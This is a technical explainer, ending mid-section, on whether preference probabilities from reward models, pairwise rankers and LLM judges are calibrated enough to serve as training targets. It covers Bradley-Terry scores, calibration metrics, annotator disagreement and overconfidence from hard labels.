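# Are the Probabilities from Reward Models and LLM Judges Calibrated Enough to Train On?

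## What a preference probability is meant to say

Developers usually train chat assistants on human comparisons late in the process. A person sees a prompt with two candidate responses, A and B, and marks the better one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings, then trained the language model to write responses that the second model scores highly.

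The language model being trained is called the policy. A penalty keeps it close to a reference policy, a fixed earlier version of the same model. The main reason, according to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), is that the learned scores are accurate only on text similar to what annotators compared.

A model that predicts human choices can replace annotators, who are slow and expensive. Its output, or a simple function of it, is a preference probability, an estimate between 0 and 1 of how likely people are to prefer response A to response B. Several training methods now use this number directly in their objective, as if it were the measured share of people who prefer A. That is safe only if the number is calibrated, meaning that among all the pairs to which the model gives probability p, people prefer A a fraction p of the time.

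A preference probability can come from three kinds of model. A reward model scores one response to a prompt at a time, so a probability requires two scores and a formula to combine them. A pairwise ranker takes both responses at once. The ranker in *LLM-Blender* (2023) joins the prompt and both responses into one sequence and computes a score for each response, so a response's score can change depending on the other response. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to compare the responses. Its probability may be the one it assigns to "A" as the next token, a percentage it writes out, or the fraction of repeated runs that end in a verdict for response A.

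Suppose 100 annotators compare A and B, 70 of them prefer A, and a judge outputs 0.95. Whether the judge is wrong, and by how much, depends on what the 0.95 is a probability of.

### From scores to probabilities

Reward models get from scores to probabilities through the Bradley-Terry model. Zermelo introduced it in 1929 to estimate playing strength, and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. For a prompt x and a score function r, it assumes that

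P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any real number into a probability. Its inverse is the logit, or log odds: logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). Under Bradley-Terry, the score difference is therefore the logit of the preference probability. A 70% preference corresponds to odds of 7 to 3 and a logit of 0.85, while a reported probability of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1 and a logit of 2.94.

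The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so the scores have no fixed zero. Suppose a reward model gives A a score of 3.00 and B a score of 2.15. The difference is 0.85, so the preference probability is 0.70. Subtracting 3 from both scores changes neither number. Rafailov and colleagues state the general result that two reward functions imply the same preference probabilities if they differ only by a function of the prompt. They also have the same training loss. Ouyang and colleagues had to pick a zero, and shifted their scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged 0.

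This is why the logistic function of a single score is not a preference probability. In the example, σ(3.00) is 0.95 and σ(2.15) is 0.90, which cannot both be chances of winning the same comparison. The harmless shift changes these values to 0.50 and 0.30. At best, σ(r) is the chance of beating an imaginary response that scores zero, and the zero point is arbitrary. Reading σ(3.00) as a preference probability gives 0.95 for a pair to which the model assigns 0.70.

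The arbitrary offset matters when scores from different prompts are compared. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) adjusted the scores of six open reward models by subtracting from each score the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt. This left the rankings within each prompt unchanged. But when they kept the top 30% of responses across all prompts, the adjustment changed between 23% and 50% of the selection and lowered its average human rating by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0 to 4 scale. So the offsets in real reward models carry some information about quality, although the Bradley-Terry loss does nothing to put them on a common scale.

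*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives one set of assumptions about people under which the formula holds. Each annotator adds a private bias to the value of each response and picks the response with the higher total, with no randomness. If the biases are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with one common scale, the fraction of annotators who pick A is exactly the logistic function of the difference in values.

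That is a strong assumption, and it constrains the probabilities even for pairs nobody has compared. If 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, Bradley-Terry requires that 84% prefer A to C. Real preferences can differ from this. Majorities can even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no set of scores reproduces their preferences. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Judging with Confidence* that a judge avoids this restriction if it outputs a probability for each pair directly.

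### What the 0.95 could be a probability of

A preference probability could mean the preference share, which is the fraction of a stated population of annotators who would prefer A. Li and colleagues define their target as the equivalent chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers a given response. The judge's 0.95 is 25 percentage points too high under this definition.

The stated population matters because groups can differ in their preferences. Ouyang and colleagues say that their models follow the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) measured how much the group matters on MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. Jha kept only the 2,885 pairs on which the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other. The two groups still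 gave different labels on 23.6% of these, counting ties as a label, and named opposite winners on 9.2%. A judge's probabilities could therefore match one group's preference shares perfectly and be badly wrong about the other's.

The probability could also mean the chance that a label favors A, which depends on how the label is produced. If the label comes from one annotator drawn at random, the chance equals the share who prefer A, 0.70. For a particular annotator with known and stable tastes, it could be close to 0 or 1. If the label is a majority vote, the chance grows with the number of voters. The table shows how often the label favors A across many pairs that each have a 70% share in a large population, with annotators drawn independently.

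| Label that serves as the check | How often it favors A | A judge that always reports 0.95 is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One random annotator | 0.70 | far too high |
| Majority of 3 | 0.78 | too high |
| Majority of 5 | 0.84 | too high |
| Majority of 15 | 0.95 | calibrated |
| Majority of 100 | above 0.999 | slightly too low |

The same stated probability, on the same pairs, is overconfident, calibrated or underconfident depending on the panel's size. A developer who asks a judge "how confident are you that A is better?" has not specified which of these rows the answer should refer to.

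*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) reports the same conflict in real data. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and each item had 100 human votes across three answers. Measured against the majority label, an oracle that reports the exact vote shares had an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.25, while an ordinary fine-tuned classifier had 0.14. The oracle's error is high because it always picks the majority answer, which makes it 100% accurate, but its confidence is only as high as that answer's vote share. A standard correction then cut the classifier's error to 0.03, but its average distance from the human vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The items came from a set selected for borderline agreement, so the gap would be smaller on easier data, though in the same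 direction.

The remaining candidate is the chance that A is objectively correct. If the prompt asks for 17 × 24, one response can be right and the other wrong whatever annotators think. The vote share is evidence about which response is right, but it isn't the probability that A is right. Suppose each annotator is right 60% of the time, independently, and neither response is more likely to be right at the outset. A vote of 70 to 30 then favors A at odds of about 11 million to 1. Real annotators share blind spots, so real odds are much shorter, and on a popular misconception the majority can be wrong. Still, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, compared vote shares with reference answers on 39 human-labeled datasets and found the shares underconfident on average, as the arithmetic suggests. They also proved that, as a crowd of independent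 annotators grows, its vote share becomes calibrated for the truth only if average accuracy approaches 100%. If annotators are right 70% of the time, for example, the correct response's share settles near 0.70, even though the majority is almost never wrong.

A judge that reports 0.95 for an arithmetic question on which annotators split 70–30 may be perfectly calibrated for correctness. But many prompts have no correct answer. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found real disagreement between annotators on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Over 75% of the disagreements they analyzed involved things like length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. In one case, annotators split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Here, the share of people who prefer an answer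 is the only one of these targets that measures how divided they are.

### Why one label per pair hides the 70

Most preference datasets record only one winner per pair. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard assumption that the annotator is drawn at random from the population, so the probability that the label is "A won" equals the share of people who prefer A. For the example pair, that probability is 70%. A pair with a share of 0.55 or 0.99 would most likely also be recorded as "A won".

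A single label doesn't show what share of annotators prefer response A, but the dataset as a whole may. Labels from random annotators are noisy but unbiased, so a model trained on thousands of similar pairs can in principle learn that A-like responses win 70% of the time. Majority labels push these shares away from one half before training starts, so a model that fits majority-of-three labels perfectly will output 0.78 instead of 0.70, however much data it is trained on.

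Some common practices remove the contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues note that the public release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement. Liu and colleagues note that Llama 3's developers collected four grades of preference, merged the top two and discarded pairs rated "slightly" or "marginally" better.

Agreement rates give a rough idea of the disagreement that single labels leave out. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If labelers were divided in the same proportion on every pair, that rate would imply a split of about 84 to 16. The real data must be a mix of near-unanimous and closely divided pairs, and single labels do not show which are which.

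Checking a judge against shares on individual pairs therefore requires several votes per pair, and such data is scarce. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) used only datasets with at least two annotators per response, and reports that many open datasets don't meet even that requirement. Two votes are very few for estimating a share. For a share near 0.70, the standard error is about 0.05 with 100 votes and about 0.20 with five. Because of the shortage, Li and colleagues had a Gemini model vote ten times on each pair under randomly sampled personas, so their shares describe a simulated population.

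Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that anonymous either-or votes show the share of people who chose each option but nothing about what produced the split. A 70–30 result among 100 people could come from 70 firm supporters of A and 30 firm supporters of B. It could also come from 100 people who all lean toward A and would each choose it seven times in ten, or from 40 who prefer A and 60 who see a tie and toss a coin. Asking the same people twice separates the first two cases, because firm supporters would repeat their answers while people who only lean toward A would contradict theirs 42% of the time. Offering a "tie" option identifies the people who see a tie. A calibrated preference probability is 0.70 in all three cases, although a developer might well want to respond to them differently.

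### Picking a winner and using the number

Much miscalibration is harmless if the judge only has to pick a winner. A wins whether the judge gives it a probability of 0.70 or 0.95, because both are above one half. Distorting the probabilities changes no verdict as long as each one stays on the same side of one half.

The situation changes when the number enters a loss as a quantity. Liu and colleagues train reward models on a soft label z, a probability that takes the place of the hard "A won", with the loss

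−z · log σ(d) − (1 − z) · log σ(−d),

where d is the score of A minus the score of B. For a single pair this loss is smallest when d equals the logit of z. A label of 0.70 asks for a gap of 0.85, and a label of 0.95 asks for 2.94, about three and a half times as much. A hard label of 1 is more extreme still, since no finite gap satisfies it. But hard labels from random annotators come out for B on 30% of such pairs, which pulls the average back to 0.70. A judge that reports 0.95 on every one of these pairs makes the same error each time, and nothing cancels it.

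Averaging miscalibrated probabilities can push training in the wrong direction, even when the judge picks the right winner in every comparison. Suppose the policy's response A is compared with two other responses, and the true probabilities that A is preferred are 0.70 and 0.20. A's win rate is the average, 0.45, so a method that reinforces responses with win rates above one half should make A less likely. If the judge instead gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.20, A's win rate becomes 0.575, and training makes A more likely.

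## How calibration is measured on preference pairs

Let p be a model's probability that people prefer response A to response B, and let y be 1 if a human label favors A and 0 if it favors B. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that also estimate their own uncertainty, writes the condition for calibration as

P(y = 1 | the model reports p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Calibration is defined over groups of pairs, so it can't be tested on a single pair. If a judge assigns a probability of 0.95 to A being preferred in one pair and the annotator picks B, that may just be chance. If it assigns 0.95 to A in each of 1,000 pairs and annotators pick A in only 700, the judge is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

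Most models give almost every pair a different probability, so too few pairs share an exact value of p for evaluators to compute a frequency. Evaluators therefore group the predictions into bins, such as 0.9 to 1.0, and treat each bin as if it held a single value.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots one point per bin, with the bin's average predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the fraction of its labels that favor A on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling noise.

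The comparison comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau in this way. It rained 7% of the time when the forecast probability was below 20%, and only half the time when the probability was 80% or more. The forecasts were informative, but the forecaster needed to adjust the probabilities.

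Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |ȳ_b − p̄_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, n is the total, ȳ_b is the fraction of labels in the bin that favor A, and p̄_b is the average prediction. Suppose 600 of a judge's 1,000 predictions fall in a bin that averages 0.95, where 70% of labels favor A, and the other 400 fall in a bin that averages 0.60, where 55% do. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.17.

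### When the winner always comes first

Preference datasets usually store each pair as a "chosen" and a "rejected" response. If the chosen response is always called A, y is 1 for every pair, a problem that Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) point out in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. The observed frequency is then 100% in every bin, whatever the model predicts, so ECE is one minus the average probability that the model gives to the chosen response.

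That quantity favors overconfidence. Suppose 70% of people prefer one response in each of many pairs, and one random annotator labels each pair. A model that reports the true share gives the chosen response 0.70 on 70% of the pairs and 0.30 on the rest. The average is 0.58, so its ECE is 0.42. A judge that reports 0.95 for the more popular response averages 0.68, so its ECE is 0.32, which is better.

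Shen and colleagues describe a fix that enters every pair twice, once with the winner first and y = 1, and once with the loser first and y = 0. The table shows the effect on the example.

| Probability reported for the more popular response | ECE, winner always first | ECE, both orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 (the true share) | 0.42 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Some evaluators instead take the larger of p and 1 − p as the model's confidence and compare it with accuracy. Shen and colleagues note that this gives the same overall ECE as entering both orders. The advantage of entering both orders is that the diagram covers the whole range from 0 to 1.

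The diagram also becomes symmetric about its center, as *RewardUQ* explains. Overconfidence makes the line too flat, so it lies above the diagonal on the left half and below it on the right. Underconfidence produces an S-shaped curve. Flipping a pair only changes the sign of the score difference, so the flipped copies add no new information about a reward model, and 1,000 pairs should still count as 1,000 when computing error bars.

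An LLM judge also needs to be queried in both orders, because it may favor whichever response it reads first, so its probability for the flipped pair isn't necessarily 1 − p. Suppose a judge always adds 0.10 to the first response's true share, and the evaluator fills in the flipped copies with 1 − p instead of querying the judge again. The bin at 0.80 then contains pairs with a true share of 0.70 and flipped copies with a true share of 0.90. If the two are equally common, they average 0.80 and the judge looks perfectly calibrated, although every probability is off by 0.10. Querying in both orders exposes the bias, because every prediction of 0.80 then has a true share of 0.70.

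### What ECE misses

ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. With a single bin and every pair entered in both orders, the average prediction and the average label are both one half, so every model gets an ECE of zero. Two bins that meet at 0.5 can also hide miscalibration. Suppose a judge reports 0.95 confidence on half the pairs and 0.55 on the other half, but the labels agree with its choice 75% of the time in each half. Its average confidence is 0.75, so its ECE is zero. Ten bins separate the two groups and give an ECE of 0.20.

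Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because each contains fewer pairs. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (Leznik, 2026) notes that random variation in the labels keeps ECE above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. If a bin has 25 pairs with a true share of 0.70, the observed fraction will miss 0.70 by about 0.07 on average. With 1,000 pairs, the typical miss is about 0.01. ECE adds up the sizes of these misses, so they don't cancel across bins. An ECE of 0.05 on a few hundred pairs may therefore be weak evidence of miscalibration, and comparing ECEs from test sets of different sizes can mislead. Simulating labels from the model's own probabilities gives a useful baseline, which is the ECE a perfectly calibrated model would get on the same test set.

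A model can get an ECE of zero even if its probabilities don't distinguish better responses from worse ones. Half of the labels favor the first response once both orders are in the data, so a model that reports 0.50 for every pair is perfectly calibrated but useless. Moving probabilities toward one half can improve the ECE of an overconfident model even if the model becomes less accurate. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels in the UltraFeedback dataset, ECE fell from 0.183 to 0.086, but the reward models lost about 5% to 7% of their peak accuracy.

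### Scores that favor the true probability

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the label:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p_i − y_i)².

Brier summed the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his original score runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the version used here. Under existing schemes, forecasters could often score better by working out which forecast the scheme favored than by working on the weather. Brier wanted a scheme that removed this advantage, and wrote that a forecaster would be "fooling nobody but himself" if he tried to beat it with unjustified zeros and ones.

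To see why, suppose that a share s of people prefer A, the label comes from one random annotator, and the model reports p. The expected score is

s(1 − p)² + (1 − s)p² = (p − s)² + s(1 − s).

The first term is smallest when p equals s, so the best report is the true share. The second term comes from disagreement between annotators, and the model can't change it. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution from which the outcome is drawn, and strictly proper if no other report does as well.

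With a true share of 0.70, the expected Brier score is 0.21 for a report of 0.70, 0.25 for 0.50 and 0.2725 for 0.95. So the overconfident judge does worse than a model that reports 0.50 for every pair, even though the judge identifies the more popular response each time. Any report above 0.90 scores worse than 0.50 here because it is further from 0.70.

Log loss is also strictly proper. For one prediction it is

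−y · log p − (1 − y) · log(1 − p).

With natural logarithms, the expected losses for the same three reports are about 0.61, 0.69 and 0.93. Log loss penalizes extreme reports more heavily than the Brier score does, and the judge's expected loss exceeds the coin flip's once it reports more than about 0.86. A report of 0.99 has an expected loss of about 1.39. A report of 1 incurs an infinite loss the first time a label favors B, whereas its expected Brier score is 0.30. Evaluators who use log loss therefore have to decide how close to 0 or 1 a probability may get, and that choice can affect the ranking of models.

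Reward models already train on log loss, since the Bradley-Terry loss is the log loss of the preference probability. This encourages predicted probabilities to match the preference rates in the training data, but it doesn't guarantee calibration on new pairs or in a model that has memorized its training labels.

Absolute error, |p − y|, is a plausible alternative that fails the test. With a share of 0.70, its expected value is 0.70 − 0.40p, which falls as p rises, so the best report is 1 rather than 0.70. Reports of 0.70, 0.95 and 1 have expected errors of 0.42, 0.32 and 0.30. These equal the misleading ECEs in the table above because listing the winner first turns ECE into absolute error.

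### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A Brier score of 0.21 could come from a poorly calibrated model with a lot of information or from a well calibrated model with less. Murphy separated the two in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). If the model reports only a limited set of distinct values P_k, each n_k times, then

Brier score = REL − RES + UNC,

with

- REL (reliability) = Σ (n_k / n)(ȳ_k − P_k)²
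- RES (resolution) = Σ (n_k / n)(ȳ_k − ȳ)²
- UNC (uncertainty) = ȳ(1 − ȳ),

where ȳ_k is the fraction of labels that favor A when the model reports P_k, and ȳ is the fraction over all pairs. The name "reliability" is confusing, because a high value is bad. It is the squared counterpart of ECE. Resolution is the amount by which the model separates pairs with different outcomes, and it lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the labels. If the data contain every pair in both orders, ȳ is one half and uncertainty is always 0.25.

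The table applies this to the running example. The reports are for the more popular response, so the flipped copies of 0.95 and 0.70 are 0.05 and 0.30.

| Report | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.0625 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.2725 | 0.93 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The overconfident judge and the calibrated one both identify the more popular response, so they have the same resolution, 0.04. The overconfident judge's exaggerated probabilities add a penalty of 0.0625, which is more than it gains from resolution.

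Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives an easier way to read the terms. Replacing each prediction with the observed frequency for that prediction improves the Brier score by the reliability term. Reliability is therefore the part of the score that a recalibration map could remove. Resolution is the difference in Brier score between these corrected predictions and a constant base-rate forecast. Zhu and Ebert, in notes on forecast verification, say that statistical correction can fix reliability but can't improve resolution, so a developer whose judge has poor resolution needs a better judge.

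*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that other proper scores split in the same way. For the 0.95 judge, the log loss of 0.93 equals 0.32 for reliability, minus 0.08 for resolution, plus 0.69 for uncertainty.

Binning also affects the Brier score decomposition. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, by Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, shows that the three terms are guaranteed to add up to the score only if all predictions within a bin are identical. Otherwise, the sum needs two more terms for the variation within bins. For 4,928 forecasts of whether sea surface temperatures would be above normal, the sum of the usual three terms exceeded the true score of 0.19 by up to 25% when there were few bins. Siegert avoids the mismatch by computing each term as a difference between actual scores.

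Small samples distort the split as well. According to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, the usual estimate of the Brier score after recalibration is too low. In the extreme case where each prediction has its own bin, the recalibrated predictions copy the labels and score zero, so the whole original Brier score appears to come from miscalibration. Fitting the recalibration on one set of pairs and scoring it on another avoids this.

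### Opposite errors that average out

Calibration describes averages, which can hide large errors. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions of calibration for problems with several outcomes. Strong calibration requires the outcome frequencies to match the whole forecast, while weak calibration checks each outcome's probability separately.

Their example is a weather forecaster who sometimes predicts a 60% chance of sun, 30% rain and 10% snow, and sometimes 40% sun, 30% rain and 30% snow. If it rains 20% of the time after the first forecast and 40% after the second, and both forecasts are equally common, it rains on 30% of these days overall. The rain forecasts therefore pass the weak test, even though both full forecasts are wrong.

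With only two outcomes, the versions are the same, because the probability of A determines the probability of B. They differ again if annotators can declare a tie or if a model ranks more than two responses. Thies and colleagues give an example with three responses whose six possible orderings are equally likely. Their model assigns one third to one ordering, one third to its reverse, and one twelfth to each of the other four. Every pairwise probability is one half, which is correct, but all six ordering probabilities are wrong. A good ECE on pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model's probability of one response beating several others at once is calibrated.

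Even with two outcomes, strong calibration doesn't make each prediction accurate. Suppose a judge reports a 0.70 probability that people prefer A on every pair. Half the pairs are coding questions where 90% of people prefer A, and half are chat questions where people split evenly. On average, 70% of people prefer A, so the judge is perfectly calibrated under the formal definition and has a reliability term of zero, even though its prediction is off by 20 percentage points on every pair.

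This would affect training because a soft label of 0.70 sets a target score gap of 0.85 on both kinds of question, whereas the true shares would set targets of 2.20 on the coding questions and zero on the chat questions. The judge's Brier score is 0.21, which is worse than the 0.17 that a model reporting the true shares would get. But a developer who has no better model for comparison won't know that 0.17 was possible.

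The practical remedy is to compute calibration separately for groups that are likely to differ, such as prompt categories or pairs where the longer response is listed first. Each split leaves fewer pairs per bin, which brings back the small-sample problem. This method also detects miscalibration only in the groups that somebody thought to check.

### Majority labels and repeated votes

All of these measures take the label as given. If the label is a majority vote, even a proper score favors the probability that the majority prefers a response, rather than the share of people who prefer it. Suppose 70% of the population prefers A on every pair, 100 annotators vote on each pair, and the evaluator keeps only the majority label. That label favors A almost every time, so reporting 0.70 gets a Brier score of about 0.09, while reporting 0.95 gets a better score of about 0.0025.

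Baan and colleagues argue from this that calibration to a majority label is the wrong test when people really disagree. Their starting requirement, which is hard to dispute, is that a model should count as perfectly calibrated if it outputs the exact distribution of human judgments. Their oracle did this but failed the majority-label test, which it could have passed only by misrepresenting the disagreement.

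The argument doesn't apply where disagreement reflects mistakes, as with the arithmetic question in the previous section. The developer then wants the probability of being correct, which can reasonably be checked against a majority vote or a reference answer.

More data doesn't solve the problem. Leznik simulated a model that predicts the true probability of every item, then tested it against labels made by rounding those probabilities to 0 or 1. Its ECE was 0.1151 with both 500 and 10,000 items. Leznik recommends keeping the labels as probabilities and comparing the average prediction in each bin with the average label. For preference data, that means using vote fractions instead of majority labels.

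Leznik also argues, mistakenly, that ECE prefers overconfident models even when each label is a single random draw. ECE averages the labels in a bin before comparing them with the predictions, but Leznik treats it as if it compared each prediction with its own label. For items with a true probability of 0.51, the average label approaches 0.51, so a prediction of 0.51 has an error near zero and a prediction of 0.99 has an error near 0.48. Leznik acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that a correct model's ECE against random labels goes to zero as the data grow.

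One label per pair is enough to measure calibration if the annotator is chosen at random. For a fixed number of labels, labeling many pairs once is better than labeling fewer pairs several times, because additional pairs reduce noise from the choice of pairs as well as from the choice of annotators.

Repeated votes also make it possible to check individual pairs. Baan and colleagues propose measuring the distance between the model's distribution and the distribution of human votes on each item. For a two-way preference, this distance is |p − vote share|. The judge that reports 0.70 for both coding and chat questions has an ECE of zero but an average distance of 0.20.

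This measure needs many votes per item. Baan and colleagues describe it as a proper scoring rule, but with one vote per item it becomes the absolute error discussed above, which is lowest on average when the report is 0 or 1. They had 100 votes per item, so the problem was small in their data. To see what a good result would look like, they used a sample of 20 of each item's votes to predict all 100. Two such samples had nearly identical distributions of errors. Their language model's errors extended much further, even after a standard correction with a single parameter that they had tuned on the test data. The correction removed some of the worst errors, but the model then closely matched the human votes on fewer items.

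If squared distance is acceptable, two votes per pair are enough. If v₁ and v₂ are independent votes by two random annotators, each 1 for A and 0 for B, the expected value of (p − v₁)(p − v₂) is exactly (p − s)². With p = 0.95 and s = 0.70, both annotators choose A 49% of the time, and the product is 0.0025. They split 42% of the time, giving −0.0475, and both choose B 9% of the time, giving 0.9025. The average is 0.0625, the square of the judge's 0.25 error. The product for any one pair is meaningless and can be negative, but the average over a few thousand pairs estimates the model's mean squared distance from the true shares. It would also detect the coding-and-chat judge's errors.

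Extra votes are expensive, so it matters which pairs get them. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates disagreement between annotators, which more votes cannot reduce, from uncertainty about the vote share, which they can. Lail tested the idea on 3,113 items with 100 human votes each, hiding most of the votes and then choosing a tenth of the items to receive another label. Choosing the items with the most estimated uncertainty about the vote share removed 15.0 units of error. Choosing those with the most total uncertainty removed only 8.2, because annotators disagreed about many of them. The much simpler rule of labeling the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3, which is statistically hard to distinguish from the best result.

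## Reward models and trained pairwise rankers

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of a probability for every possible next word. It learns from comparisons, each made up of a prompt, the response an annotator chose and the response the annotator rejected. The model scores the two responses separately. If d is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the loss for that comparison is

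−log σ(d).

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.36 at a gap of 0.85 and 0.05 at a gap of 2.94. This is log loss, which is strictly proper, so training should in principle make the predicted probability match the preference share.

To see how training reaches that point, suppose ten annotators label the same pair, seven for A and three for B, and let d now be the gap between A's score and B's (A minus B). The slope of the loss determines how hard each label pushes on the gap, so an "A won" label pushes it up by 1 − σ(d) and a "B won" label pushes it down by σ(d). At a gap of 0.85, seven upward pushes of 0.30 and three downward pushes of 0.70 both total 2.1, so the gap doesn't change. At a gap of 2.94, where the model's probability for A is 0.95, the upward pushes total only 0.35 and the downward pushes total 2.85, so training shrinks the gap.

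### Why hard labels lead to overconfidence

Most datasets have one label per pair, so the opposing pushes have to come from other, similar pairs. This works as long as the model treats similar pairs alike, but a large model can instead memorize each training pair. A pair labeled "A won" then gets only upward pushes, which shrink as the gap grows but never reach zero, so the gap keeps widening throughout training.

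Once a model ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores always lowers the training loss, but it can raise the loss on new pairs. For example, a model with a score gap of 0.85 on every pair gives its preferred response a probability of 0.70. If it picks the annotator's choice on 70% of new pairs, it is calibrated on them, and its log loss there is 0.61. Doubling the gaps raises the probability to 0.84. The loss then falls from 0.36 to 0.17 on the training pairs but rises from 0.61 to 0.68 on the new ones. Accuracy stays at 70%, so a developer who tracks only accuracy won't notice that the model has become overconfident.

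The simplest protection is to stop training early. During the first pass through the data, every comparison is new to the model, so it can't lower its loss by memorizing labels. Penalties that keep the weights or scores small also limit the gaps between scores.

### What a pairwise ranker does differently

PairRM is an open pairwise ranker that some self-play methods use to produce training targets. It builds on PairRanker, the *LLM-Blender* ranker that reads two responses together and gives them scores a and b. *LLM-Blender* treats a − b as the model's confidence that the first response is better. This difference can be any real number, so a developer who wants a probability has to convert it, usually with σ(a − b).

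Whether that conversion is right depends on the training loss. As printed in the paper, the loss for a pair that the first response wins is −log σ(a), which places no constraint on b. A model could bring this loss close to zero by giving every response a very high score. Presumably the loss used in practice also pushes the loser's score down, which would make it −log σ(a) − log σ(−b). If the first response wins 70% of the time, that loss is lowest on average at a = 0.85 and b = −0.85, so a − b is 1.69 and σ(a − b) is 0.84. This is too high because each score already contains the full log odds, and subtracting them counts the log odds twice. If the loss instead depends directly on a − b, as a reward model's does, σ(a − b) is 0.70.

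The meaning of a ranker's probability also depends on how its training pairs were labeled. The PairRanker experiments used no human preferences for training. Eleven open language models answered 100,000 training prompts, and the response in each pair that was more similar to a reference answer, as measured by automatic metrics such as BERTScore, was labeled the better one. A well calibrated 0.70 from this ranker would mean a 70% chance that the first response is closer to a reference answer that the ranker isn't given. PairRM's training data include human comparisons, so its output may be closer to the share of people who would prefer the first response.

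PairRanker can also give conflicting results when the order of the responses is swapped. The researchers shuffled the order during training to reduce this, and by default they combine both orders when ranking responses. Averaging the score gaps from both orders also gives a consistent probability. If A's score is 1.20 higher than B's when A comes first and 0.50 higher when A comes second, the average gap is 0.85 and the probability that A is better is 0.70. However, averaging doesn't correct gaps that are too large in both orders.

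A pairwise ranker's main theoretical advantage is that it can represent cyclic preferences. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. A pairwise ranker can assign a probability of 0.70 to all three preferences. A reward model can't, because a probability of 0.70 requires a score gap of 0.85, and its three gaps must add up to zero around the loop. Its loss is lowest when it gives all three responses the same score, which makes every probability 0.50. It would still pass a calibration test, as would any model that always assigns 0.50.

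It will learn to do this only if its training labels contain cycles. Human comparisons can contain cycles, but the labels in *LLM-Blender* don't, because each metric puts all the responses to a prompt in a single order for a given reference answer.

A small experiment by Thies and colleagues suggests that converting pairwise probabilities into single scores can make calibration worse. They predicted how people would rank 15 films and, in a separate dataset, six German political parties. A method that used a separate classifier for each pair of items had the best calibrated pairwise probabilities, but calibration became poor when the researchers converted these probabilities into one score per item. The datasets have only 602 and 170 rows. The pairwise method also included an extra calibration step, which may explain why it was better calibrated than the other methods. That step can't explain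 why calibration got worse after the conversion, because the conversion started from the same probabilities.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of PairRM's calibration. *LLM-Blender* evaluates PairRanker by the quality of the responses it selects and by how well its rankings agree with ChatGPT's, and neither test checks the probabilities. Hard labels widen the gaps between a ranker's scores just as they do for a reward model, so it is safer to assume PairRM is overconfident until somebody measures its calibration.

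### Anthropic's 2022 preference models

The best evidence that the logistic loss can produce good probabilities comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). In it, Bai, Jones and colleagues tested the reward models behind an early Anthropic assistant, which they call preference models. Crowdworkers chatted with language models and saw two possible responses at each turn. They chose the more helpful response in the helpfulness task and the more harmful one in the harmlessness task, where they tried to provoke bad behavior. The preference models had 13 million to 52 billion parameters and typically trained for a single pass over the data.

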